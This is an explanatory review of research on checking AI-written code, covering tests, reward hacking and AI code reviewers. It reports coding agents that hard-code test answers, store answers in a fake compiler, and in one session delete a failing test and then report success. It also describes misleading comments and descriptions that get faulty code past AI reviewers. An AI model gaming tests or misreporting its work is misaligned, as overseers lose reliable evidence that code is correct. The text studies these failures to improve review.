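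Such careful reading is slow. The programs in the later university experiments were 146 to 209 lines long, and some students had sessions of up to four hours for one program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Even at 200 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines would take 50 hours. The case study describes a project where reading all the code was not realistic, so the people in charge had to rely on other forms of control.

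### Reading tests without running them

Pull requests often include tests, and some developers recommend reading those first to learn what the change should do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice with 92 developers, most of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each reviewed one or two changes to an open-source Java project. The researchers had planted most of the bugs in these changes. Some participants saw the tests first, some the program code first, and some only the program code. They read and commented on the changes in a browser, so the experiment covers reading tests, not running them.

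| Share found | Tests first | Program code first | Program code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the program | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintenance problems in the program | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | Not shown |

Having tests to read did not help participants find bugs in the program, even when they started with the tests. Every group missed at least two thirds of these bugs. Those who started with the tests found significantly more bugs in the tests themselves, which is useful because a faulty test can let wrong code pass. But they found significantly fewer maintenance problems in the program, such as misleading names. Review time did not differ significantly between the two groups that saw tests.

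A test that nobody has run only describes how the program should behave for one input. That description can clarify the requirement, and some developers in Spadini and colleagues' survey valued tests for this reason. But to get evidence that the program behaves that way, the reviewer needs to run the test or see a reliable record that someone else has run it.

Only 18 of the 103 developers surveyed said they always or almost always started with the tests. Several considered tests less important than the program, and some said tests were often too poor to learn from. Others followed the order in which their review tool listed the files.

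### Comparing tests with explanations

An indirect comparison favors tests. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from comments on AI-written assertions, while Fakhoury and colleagues found that judging two tests more than doubled the share of correct choices. But the studies had different participants and tasks, so the difference between their results is not an estimate of how much better tests are. Kaufman and Murali's participants judged a single assertion about a function they assumed was correct, and Fakhoury and colleagues' participants chose a whole program from a list that the tests had shortened.

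Reviewers can also over-rely on AI when they are able to run its code. Participants in the experiments by Kabir and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues ran code and still accepted many wrong answers and programs. Neither experiment included a group that could only read explanations, so they don't measure how much worse people would have done without running the code.

The strongest reason to prefer tests is therefore logical rather than experimental. If the author's explanation omits a fault or falsely denies it, a reviewer can't find the fault by reading the explanation alone, but can still find it by running an input that triggers it, as several people did with the tied letter pairs.

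An explanation can also help a reviewer choose what to test. The explanations that seemed to help in the AutoSD experiment contained values from the running program. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns an explanation of a bug into code, including conditions that should be true when the bug occurs and false otherwise. A computer can check these conditions as the program runs.

AutoCodeSherpa also produces property-based tests, which check a general rule on many inputs instead of one expected result. For a sorting function, the rule might be that each item in the result is no smaller than the one before it. A test built from one bug report mainly covers that bug, so a patch may pass it and still break something else. The paper examines whether property-based tests can filter out wrong patches written by coding agents.

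### Security flaws and other faults that tests rarely reach

Most tests check that a program works when used as intended. A security flaw often lets an attacker choose input that makes the program do something extra, as with the two dots in the /safedir example.

Running more random tests helps little. Random text would almost never contain a path that starts with /safedir and then leads outside it to a real file, so thousands of tests could pass. The risk can still be large, because an attacker will look for such a path deliberately and needs only one.

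Tests that compare inputs and outputs cannot catch every flaw. Signatures made with a poor source of random numbers, as in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, can still be valid, so a test of their validity will pass every time, and *p* in the formula is zero. A reviewer who reads the code and knows which sources are safe can spot this flaw immediately.

Other flaws appear only in an environment that ordinary tests don't include. For example, a test with the genuine server cannot reveal the missing certificate checks in the study by Mousavi and colleagues. The tester has to set up a server that presents someone else's certificate and check that the program refuses to connect.

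Reviewers also want more from a security repair than passing tests. Iannone and colleagues describe a typical process in which a tool proposes one or more repairs, possibly after running tests, and a person then inspects them. The person mainly judges whether the repair is correct, but also whether other developers can read and maintain it.

A reviewer who knows about a particular kind of flaw can write a test that targets it. For the /safedir function, a property-based test could check that the real location of every opened file is inside the directory. The reviewer would tell the test to generate paths containing ".." and symbolic links. The same rule applies to every path, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out each expected result.

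If half of the generated paths led from /safedir to real files outside it, three tests would expose the fault 87.5 percent of the time. But the reviewer can write such tests only if they already know about path traversal or learn about it from someone else. An explanation such as "this function does not resolve '..' before checking the path" would be enough for them to write the tests.

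## What does a passed test prove when an AI wrote the tests or was trained on them?

A passed test is weak evidence that code is correct when the same model wrote both, because the model can misread the request and then write a test that expects the wrong result. It is also weak evidence when the model could see the tests, because code can pass known tests without meeting the requirement. Tests that people write and keep from the model avoid both problems, but wrong code can still pass them. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimate that about 11 percent of the AI-written patches that passed such tests were wrong.

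### A function and its tests with the same mistake

Suppose an auction site counts a bid only if nobody else has bid the same amount. Someone asks a model for a function that returns "the unique bids in increasing order", and the model writes this function and three tests:

```python
def unique_bids(bids):
    return sorted(set(bids))

assert unique_bids([7, 4, 9]) == [4, 7, 9]
assert unique_bids([4, 7, 7, 9]) == [4, 7, 9]
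assert unique_bids([]) == []
```

The model's function passes all three tests, but it treats "unique" as "without repeats" and keeps one copy of each bid. For the bids 4, 7, 7 and 9, it returns 4, 7 and 9. The site needs 4 and 9, because two people bid 7.

One test uses a list with a repeated bid, the kind of input that should expose the mistake. It passes because its expected result comes from the same misreading of the request as the code. Although the tests look thorough, this pass shows only that the code matches the model's misreading.

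The second test also makes the mistake harder to fix. A correct function would keep only the bids that appear once:

```python
return sorted(b for b in bids if bids.count(b) == 1)
```

This version fails the second test, and a programmer who sees the failure may decide that the correction is wrong.

A reviewer can catch the mistake by reading the second test and asking whether 7 should be in the result. This takes less work than tracing the code, but reviewers can still miss the mistake. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

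Adding tests does not expose a misreading if the new tests share it with the code. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are wrong, and in eight of those the tests share the code's misreading. Even if the tests reject the other 12 wrong changes and pass all 80 correct ones, eight of the 88 changes that pass (about 9 percent) are wrong.

### Tests generated from faulty code

A model may also write tests based on what the code does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often such tests assert faulty behavior as correct. The researchers planted small faults in 145 real pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect.

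Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received the old code and the faulty new code and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed. The researchers then ran each test on the faulty code and on the original, correct code.

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on faulty code, failed on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
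| Failed on faulty code, passed on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required the faulty behavior, like the second auction test, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

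In practice, the few tests that revealed faults would probably not have reached a reviewer. Test-writing tools usually treat the current code as correct, and they repair or discard any test that fails on it. The researchers kept the failing tests only to count them. If a tool keeps only passing tests, their passing is almost no evidence that the code is right.

The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project. Between 83 and 91 percent still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied, and most of the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The project's own tests would have exposed the fault at some point in 36 percent of cases in SciPy, but in only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

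These figures apply to tests that a small model wrote from code, with no separate statement of the requirement. A stronger model that also had the request might do better. The faults were also planted rather than caused by misreading a request, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model makes the same misreading in both the code and the tests. The paper cites an earlier study of short functions, in which writing tests from faulty code likewise lowered the share of faults the tests detected, from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

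### Wrong patches that pass tests written by people

Wang and colleagues studied tests that are independent of the model, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to Python projects. An AI tool receives the problem report and a copy of the project, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the tool cannot see, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

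Wang and colleagues examined all 877 plausible patches from the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed.

They then looked for faults that even the full set of tests missed. A language model compared each patch with the developers' own fix and tried to write a test that one would pass and the other fail. It found a difference in behavior for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent. A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, because a problem report may leave some details open, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. For the other 51, they could not tell from the report or the project what the code should do.

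Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. One of the 22 was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The AI-written patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the benchmark's tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

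The 11 percent estimate includes only patches that were certainly wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 31 percent. The requirement was too vague to settle the undecided cases, and better tests alone would not fix that. The three tools date from early 2025 or earlier, so current agents may have a different error rate.

EvalPlus, by Liu and colleagues, was an early response to weak tests. It used a language model and automatic changes to existing inputs to add more tests to two collections of short Python problems. Researchers now face the same problem with tests for changes to whole projects.

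### Wrong behavior and poor style

A patch can behave correctly and still be unfit to merge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The main analysis covered patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. METR therefore measured the AI tools against that rate instead of 100 percent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

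This doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong. For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. They could reject a patch that worked because it was wordy and ignored the project's conventions. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style.

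Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, improved mainly on quality.

The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the AI tools could not revise their patches after a review, as a human author could. METR's result therefore measures whether a first attempt is ready to merge. Wang and colleagues' 11 percent is the better guide to how often a passing patch does the wrong thing.

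### Code written to satisfy known tests

A coding agent at work can often see the tests its code must pass, which the SWE-bench tools could not. Suppose the auction site's owner supplies a correct test, in which the bids 4, 7, 7 and 9 must give 4 and 9. An agent could write a function that checks for this exact list and returns 4 and 9. The function would pass the test but fail on almost any other list with a repeated bid.

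Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. Training that rewards passed tests can reinforce this behavior. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited faults in scoring code, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain an existing answer instead of solving the problem, mostly on the hardest problems.

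Whether an agent cheats may depend on whether it can pass honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. For nine problems, the tests conflicted with the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers.

| Agent | Wrote test answers into the code, 145 clear problems | Same, nine problems with unfair tests |
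|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The figures in the last column represent only four, three and two problems, but they differ widely. The difference suggests that a test with a wrong expected result does harm in two ways. The second auction test hides the original mistake, and it could also make a later agent that understands the requirement choose between writing correct code and passing the test.

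Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, covers 25 scenarios in which agents do programming and other ordinary tasks. In results published by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article by InternetUA, reports that in the same tests Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

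A low published rate of cheating may not hold for a team that tells its agents that passing the tests is enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

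There is less evidence from everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, an agent that was supposed to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. Every remaining test could pass, and a reviewer who saw only the results would see no sign of trouble. The deletion would still appear in the list of changes, so it is worth reading changes to test files even when every test passes.

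### Writing the tests without the code

Tests can regain some independence if their author works from the requirement and never sees the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had language models produce expected results from business requirements, without the code or any example results. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the programs under test, which came from a collection of real bugs. This is encouraging, because tests that merely recorded the programs' behavior would agree more closely with the programs.

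A model that writes tests without seeing the code can still misread the request. If it takes "unique" to mean "without repeats", it can write the same wrong auction test whether or not it has seen the function. Writing the tests before the code has the same weakness if one model writes both. A different model may read the request differently, but in the study by Tambon and colleagues, three models misread the same ambiguous request.

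Having a computer run the test impartially doesn't make the test itself correct. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-written test oracles, and in 65 of them the model wrote the oracle while some other mechanism did the checking. That mechanism can check whether the code agrees with the oracle, but not whether the oracle agrees with the requirement.

The person who wants the feature is a better source of expected results. The auction's owner knows that two equal bids cancel each other out, and could make that clear with one example. People can also get expected results wrong, as some participants in Fakhoury and colleagues' study did, but their mistakes are less likely to match the model's. So a reviewer with little time should read the expected results before the code that produces them, starting with inputs that the request does not clearly cover.

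### Hidden tests

Hiding some tests from the agent makes it harder for the agent to write code that passes them without being correct. How much this helps depends on what the hidden tests check.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test could require all three in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

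The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The gap was larger for bigger programs. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, with an agent passing every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

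Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, a label that seems too broad. In one clear case, an agent's supposed compiler was 2,900 lines of stored answers to the test inputs. But the gap could also arise if an agent implemented each feature properly and the features didn't work together. The cause hardly matters to a reviewer deciding whether to approve the code, because in both cases the visible tests make the program look far better than it is.

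Hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones are less useful. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the clear problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and hidden test using shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. Failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating either, because a few genuine attempts failed a single one by being slow or missing an unusual case. The researchers found it more useful to have an AI judge read the code.

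Hidden tests also become a weaker check if an agent learns which ones failed and tries again, because it is then working to satisfy those tests too. And a hidden test can't catch a misreading that its author shares. If the auction's hidden tests also treated "unique" as "without repeats", the wrong function would pass them and the correct one would fail.

### Random inputs and stated properties

Property-based tests are another remedy. They check a general rule on many random inputs generated when the test runs, so an agent can't store the answers in advance.

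The rule has to be strict enough to rule out the wrong code. For the auction, a model might propose that the result must be in increasing order, contain no repeats and include only amounts that someone bid. A correct result meets all three rules, but so does the wrong function's result, so the function would pass a million random tests. It would fail if the rule were that an amount appears in the result if and only if exactly one person bid it. Only someone who has understood the requirement would write that rule, so a reviewer needs to read the rules as carefully as any expected result.

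Whether tests reveal the fault also depends on their inputs. If each test draws five bids at random between 1 and 1,000,000, only about one list in 100,000 will contain a repeated bid, so the fault will almost never show. If the bids range from 1 to 10, about 70 percent of the lists will contain a repeated bid.

A property can also be too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) uses the example of sorting, where reasonable properties are that the result is in order, contains the same items and leaves the original list unchanged. Suppose a program sorts customers by surname and two of them are called Smith. If nobody specified which Smith comes first, a test that requires one particular order will reject correct programs.

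The case for properties rests mostly on logic so far. These sources do not measure how many wrong AI-written changes properties catch in ordinary review. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared each patch with a known correct one rather than a stated rule. Their tool found differences in behavior for 56 of 133 patches, while two ordinary test generators found none. However, one generator produced tests for only three patches and the other for only 40, so the comparison overstates their tool's advantage.

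Reviewers seldom have a program they know is correct to compare the AI's code with. They can sometimes ask a second model or a colleague to write an independent version, then run both on the same random inputs. If one version of the auction function returns 4, 7 and 9 for a list and the other returns 4 and 9, the reviewer still doesn't know which is right, but can ask the person who requested the function whether 7 should be included.

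## Do AI reviewers catch the wrong code that people approve?

AI reviewers catch much of the wrong code that people approve, but they also miss a lot. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs from the history of public software projects and showed AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them. For pull requests that projects had merged before anyone noticed the bug, the best AI reviewer mentioned the bug in its first five comments 64 percent of the time. In other experiments, AI reviewers accepted from 1 to 78 percent of wrong code, and the rate seems to depend more on the kind of bug than on the model.

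### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges whether code meets a given requirement. It may receive a single function, or it may be an agent that can search files and run tests in a copy of the whole project. It returns a verdict, a list of comments or both. Some developers also ask it to explain a rejection and propose a fix.

For example, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave an OpenAI reviewing model the /safedir task and a ChatGPT answer that checked whether the file's absolute path started with the directory's name. The model wrote that people could get around this check with symbolic links or a similarly named directory. A file in /safedir_old, for instance, also has a path that starts with "/safedir", which is easy to miss.

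Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer can accept wrong code or reject correct code. Its review can also mislead developers, who may approve a faulty change because the AI found nothing wrong, or rewrite working code because the AI convincingly described a fault that doesn't exist.

### Rejecting correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) found that the AI reviewers' main problem was rejecting correct code too often. Jin and Chen gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models could not run the code. They were asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

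Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November and averaged the original results. In those averages, the models rejected 41.9 percent of correct programs and accepted 11.5 percent of buggy ones when asked only for a verdict. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 60.7 percent of correct programs and accepted 7.9 percent of buggy ones. Sensitivity (*d′*) works out at roughly 1.4 for the verdict alone and 1.1 with the explanation and fix. Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore made the models more likely to reject code, but no better at telling wrong code from right.

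Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 model explanations of false rejections. In 48 percent, the reason given was an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14 percent included a requirement that nobody had stated.

Even when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, a developer who relied on its explanation might look for the fault in the wrong place. The explanations nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong result, but identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task collection.

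To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen treated each proposed fix as something to test. They built a filter that runs both the original program and the fix on the collection's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generated from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

- Both pass and give the same outputs: the fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
- The original passes and the fix fails: the fix broke working code, so the filter overturns the rejection.
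- The original fails and the fix passes: the filter keeps the rejection.
- Both fail: the filter falls back on the collection's own tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

On three task collections, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 55 to 16 percent, from 69 to 29 percent and from 51 to 24 percent. In most cases it also let through slightly more of the buggy programs, because some of them passed weak tests. Its advantage is that nobody has to judge how convincing an objection sounds.

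### The same programs with corrected labels

Farrag gave the same programs and Java translations of some of them to six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8. The bugs came from the original collections and were mostly small faults planted in short programs.

Farrag first checked whether the programs' labels were right. In one collection, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs had passed. Farrag removed programs that did not compile and those whose labels conflicted with the strongest available tests. That left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy.

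| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Correct programs rejected, after the first check of labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Correct programs rejected, after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Some of the apparent false rejections were right, so further corrections were necessary. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the rejected programs and eventually found 79 supposedly correct programs that were wrong. One program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7, it returned 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

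The corrected figures may overstate how well the AI reviewers perform, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected. A wrong program that every model accepted could still be labeled "correct".

Even with the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected only 20.3 percent of correct Python programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, about a third of the earlier average. Better models probably account for some of the improvement, but the settings and instructions also changed. Asking for an explanation and a fix still made models reject more correct programs, and the proportional increase was similar in both experiments.

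The extra false alarms come with explanations and fixes that a developer can check. When a model correctly rejected a program, AI judges found that its explanation identified the planted fault 99.5 percent of the time, and 93.1 percent of the accompanying fixes passed the task's tests. But when a model rejected a program that still counted as correct after the corrections, 28.9 percent of its fixes failed the tests or did not run. If 10 percent of programs were buggy, about a third of the rejections would be of correct code, so a developer who applied every fix without testing it would break some working programs.

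An AI reviewer that can run code may still not run the code it is reviewing. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 of the Python programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct, though some of those 26 may really have been wrong. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, so it never tested the submitted program for the fault it was reporting.

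### Wrong patches that had passed their tests

Wrong changes to real projects can look reasonable. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes one to Django, a Python framework for building websites. An AI agent was asked to make a database filter reject any value other than True or False. It added a test and a check that the value was one of those two. But the number 1 passes this check because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

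*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 Django patches written by AI agents. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stronger tests and a later check of every label.

Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. They received the problem report and the project with the patch applied, and they could run commands and write tests. They could not see the official fix or the benchmark's tests. They were told to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional fault that mattered.

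| Wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

All three models did better with more effort, although Sonnet's improvement from low to high effort narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort, while the smaller models kept improving.

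Changing the model mattered less, at least at high effort. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches and Opus at medium effort rejected 29, though Haiku's reviews cost about 8 percent as much as Opus's. With so few patches, there could still be a moderate difference in accuracy.

The models usually rejected 6 to 11 percent of correct patches, though Haiku at medium effort rejected 20 percent. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, review by Opus at high effort would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7 to 8.8 percent. This improvement is useful, but too small for AI review to replace other checks.

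Some of the accepted patches may count as wrong only because the stronger tests checked behavior that the problem report didn't require. This may be true of 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the other 23, or 35 percent. However, Opus itself judged what the reports required, and no person checked its judgments.

Django's history is public, so the models may have seen the official fixes in training. Given only a problem report, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the lines in the official fix that were not in the report. Remembering the fix did not seem to help it review patches. When its review drew on memory of the fix, it accepted 71 percent of wrong patches, compared with 46 percent otherwise. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

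Shen develops Trust My Bot, the tool that motivated the experiment. It requires an AI review each time a developer sends code to a shared project. Zhang is also a member of Trust My Bot, and Wang declares no competing interest. The main finding, that no setting reliably stopped wrong patches, is not favorable to the tool.

### Why planted bugs may be easier to find

AI reviewers accepted about 1 percent of buggy programs in Farrag's experiment and about half of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap probably comes from code size, since a short function is easier to judge than a change to Django, and the origin of the bugs may also matter.

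A planted fault usually sits in a program that otherwise works, so the surrounding code shows what the author meant. A model's misreading can affect the whole program, as in the auction function, and a reviewing model that makes the same mistake will find nothing wrong. Shen's patches had also passed tests that filtered out the more obvious failures.

Farrag's corrections identified 79 supposedly correct programs with faults that nobody had planted. The published figures imply that, when asked for an explanation and a fix, the models accepted these programs about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for programs already known to be buggy in the same experiment. The true gap could be larger, because Farrag found most of these faults by examining programs that a model had rejected. But people wrote many of these programs, and some of the faults appear only with extremely large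 numbers, so the faults are not typical of errors in AI-written code.

Planted bugs can also be hard to find. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each one at least once in three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than a set of natural errors in ChatGPT's code, partly because people had already caught every error in that set. The researchers warn that the inserted bugs differed considerably from the errors models naturally make.

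Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs that developers had found and fixed, rather than on planted ones. They didn't tell the AI reviewers whether a change contained a bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64 percent of those discovered after merging. AI reviewers seem to have more trouble with the bugs that people miss, though they still find many of them.

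AI reviewers did worse on large pull requests and on bugs that required understanding distant parts of the project. They also did much worse on private code from a large company, partly because more of its bugs required that understanding. The experiment measured only whether the known bug appeared among the first five comments, so it doesn't show how many of the other comments were false alarms.

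### Can an explanation mislead an AI reviewer?

Neither of the November experiments tested whether the author's explanation could mislead an AI reviewer. Shen and colleagues withheld the messages of the agents that wrote the patches, and Farrag supplied only a requirement with each program. In practice, an AI reviewer usually sees a pull request description and comments, often written by another model.

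In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by adding the comment "correct code" to the top of correct and incorrect programs. The table shows the results for Python.

| Model | Wrong programs accepted, without the comment and with it | Right programs accepted, without the comment and with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9%, 49.0% | 84.7%, 92.2% |
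| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3%, 34.7% | 64.2%, 82.8% |

The comment made both models more willing to accept any program, but it hardly changed their ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Comments that described the wrong task made the models less willing to accept programs, and GPT-4o then accepted only 60.5 percent of correct Python programs. Asking the models to write test cases before judging did not solve the problem. Both models are now old, so the size of these effects may not apply to current ones.

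Newer models may be more easily misled by false claims that code is safe than by false claims that it is unsafe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked eleven model configurations to look for security faults in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing.

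The false reassurances lowered detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while the false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A false alarm about a missing check often led the model to look for the check and find it, but a false reassurance gave it less reason to look. In the /safedir case, a note saying "the path is already canonicalized" would therefore be more dangerous than one wrongly saying that it isn't.

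Telling a model to treat the notes as unverified claims helped on the first examples but not on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were false. This raised accuracy by 12 points for one model (*p* = 0.002), but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao also review other experiments, whose results differ on how serious the problem is. Alexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly refined misleading pull request descriptions until 32 of 33 real security faults got past AI reviewers, though cruder descriptions sometimes made the reviewers suspicious. Thornton tested leading models on 100 samples and found that misleading comments had no significant effect. ALIBI found that hiding unverifiable comments from the AI reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them.

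Yang and colleagues also found cases in which AI reviewers missed real bugs because they relied on a misleading description or comment. AI reviewers can therefore make the same mistake as people, and a second model is not an independent check if it relies on the first model's description of the code.

### Do people catch more with an AI review?

An AI review can help people write more complete reviews, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch the most serious bugs. In encouraging early work, McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiqued ChatGPT's Python code. They compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code.

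CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than these reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, people judging the critiques preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63 percent of the time. But both models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones.

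When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone and invented fewer bugs than the model alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly seem to have filtered out its mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to recheck answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". People who read its critiques found a serious fault in 24 percent of the answers it flagged. When other people rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent. This suggests that AI critiques can expose errors people have approved. However, most of the answers were not code, the critiqued answers were only those CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique might have persuaded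 some people that a good answer was bad.

A controlled experiment with ordinary code review was less favorable to AI reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) asked 29 developers to review code unaided, with a review written by ChatGPT, or with a simulated perfect AI review that listed every important problem. Yang and colleagues report that AI-written reviews redirected the developers' attention and helped them find additional minor problems, but no additional serious ones. The reviews also did not save the developers time or make them more confident.

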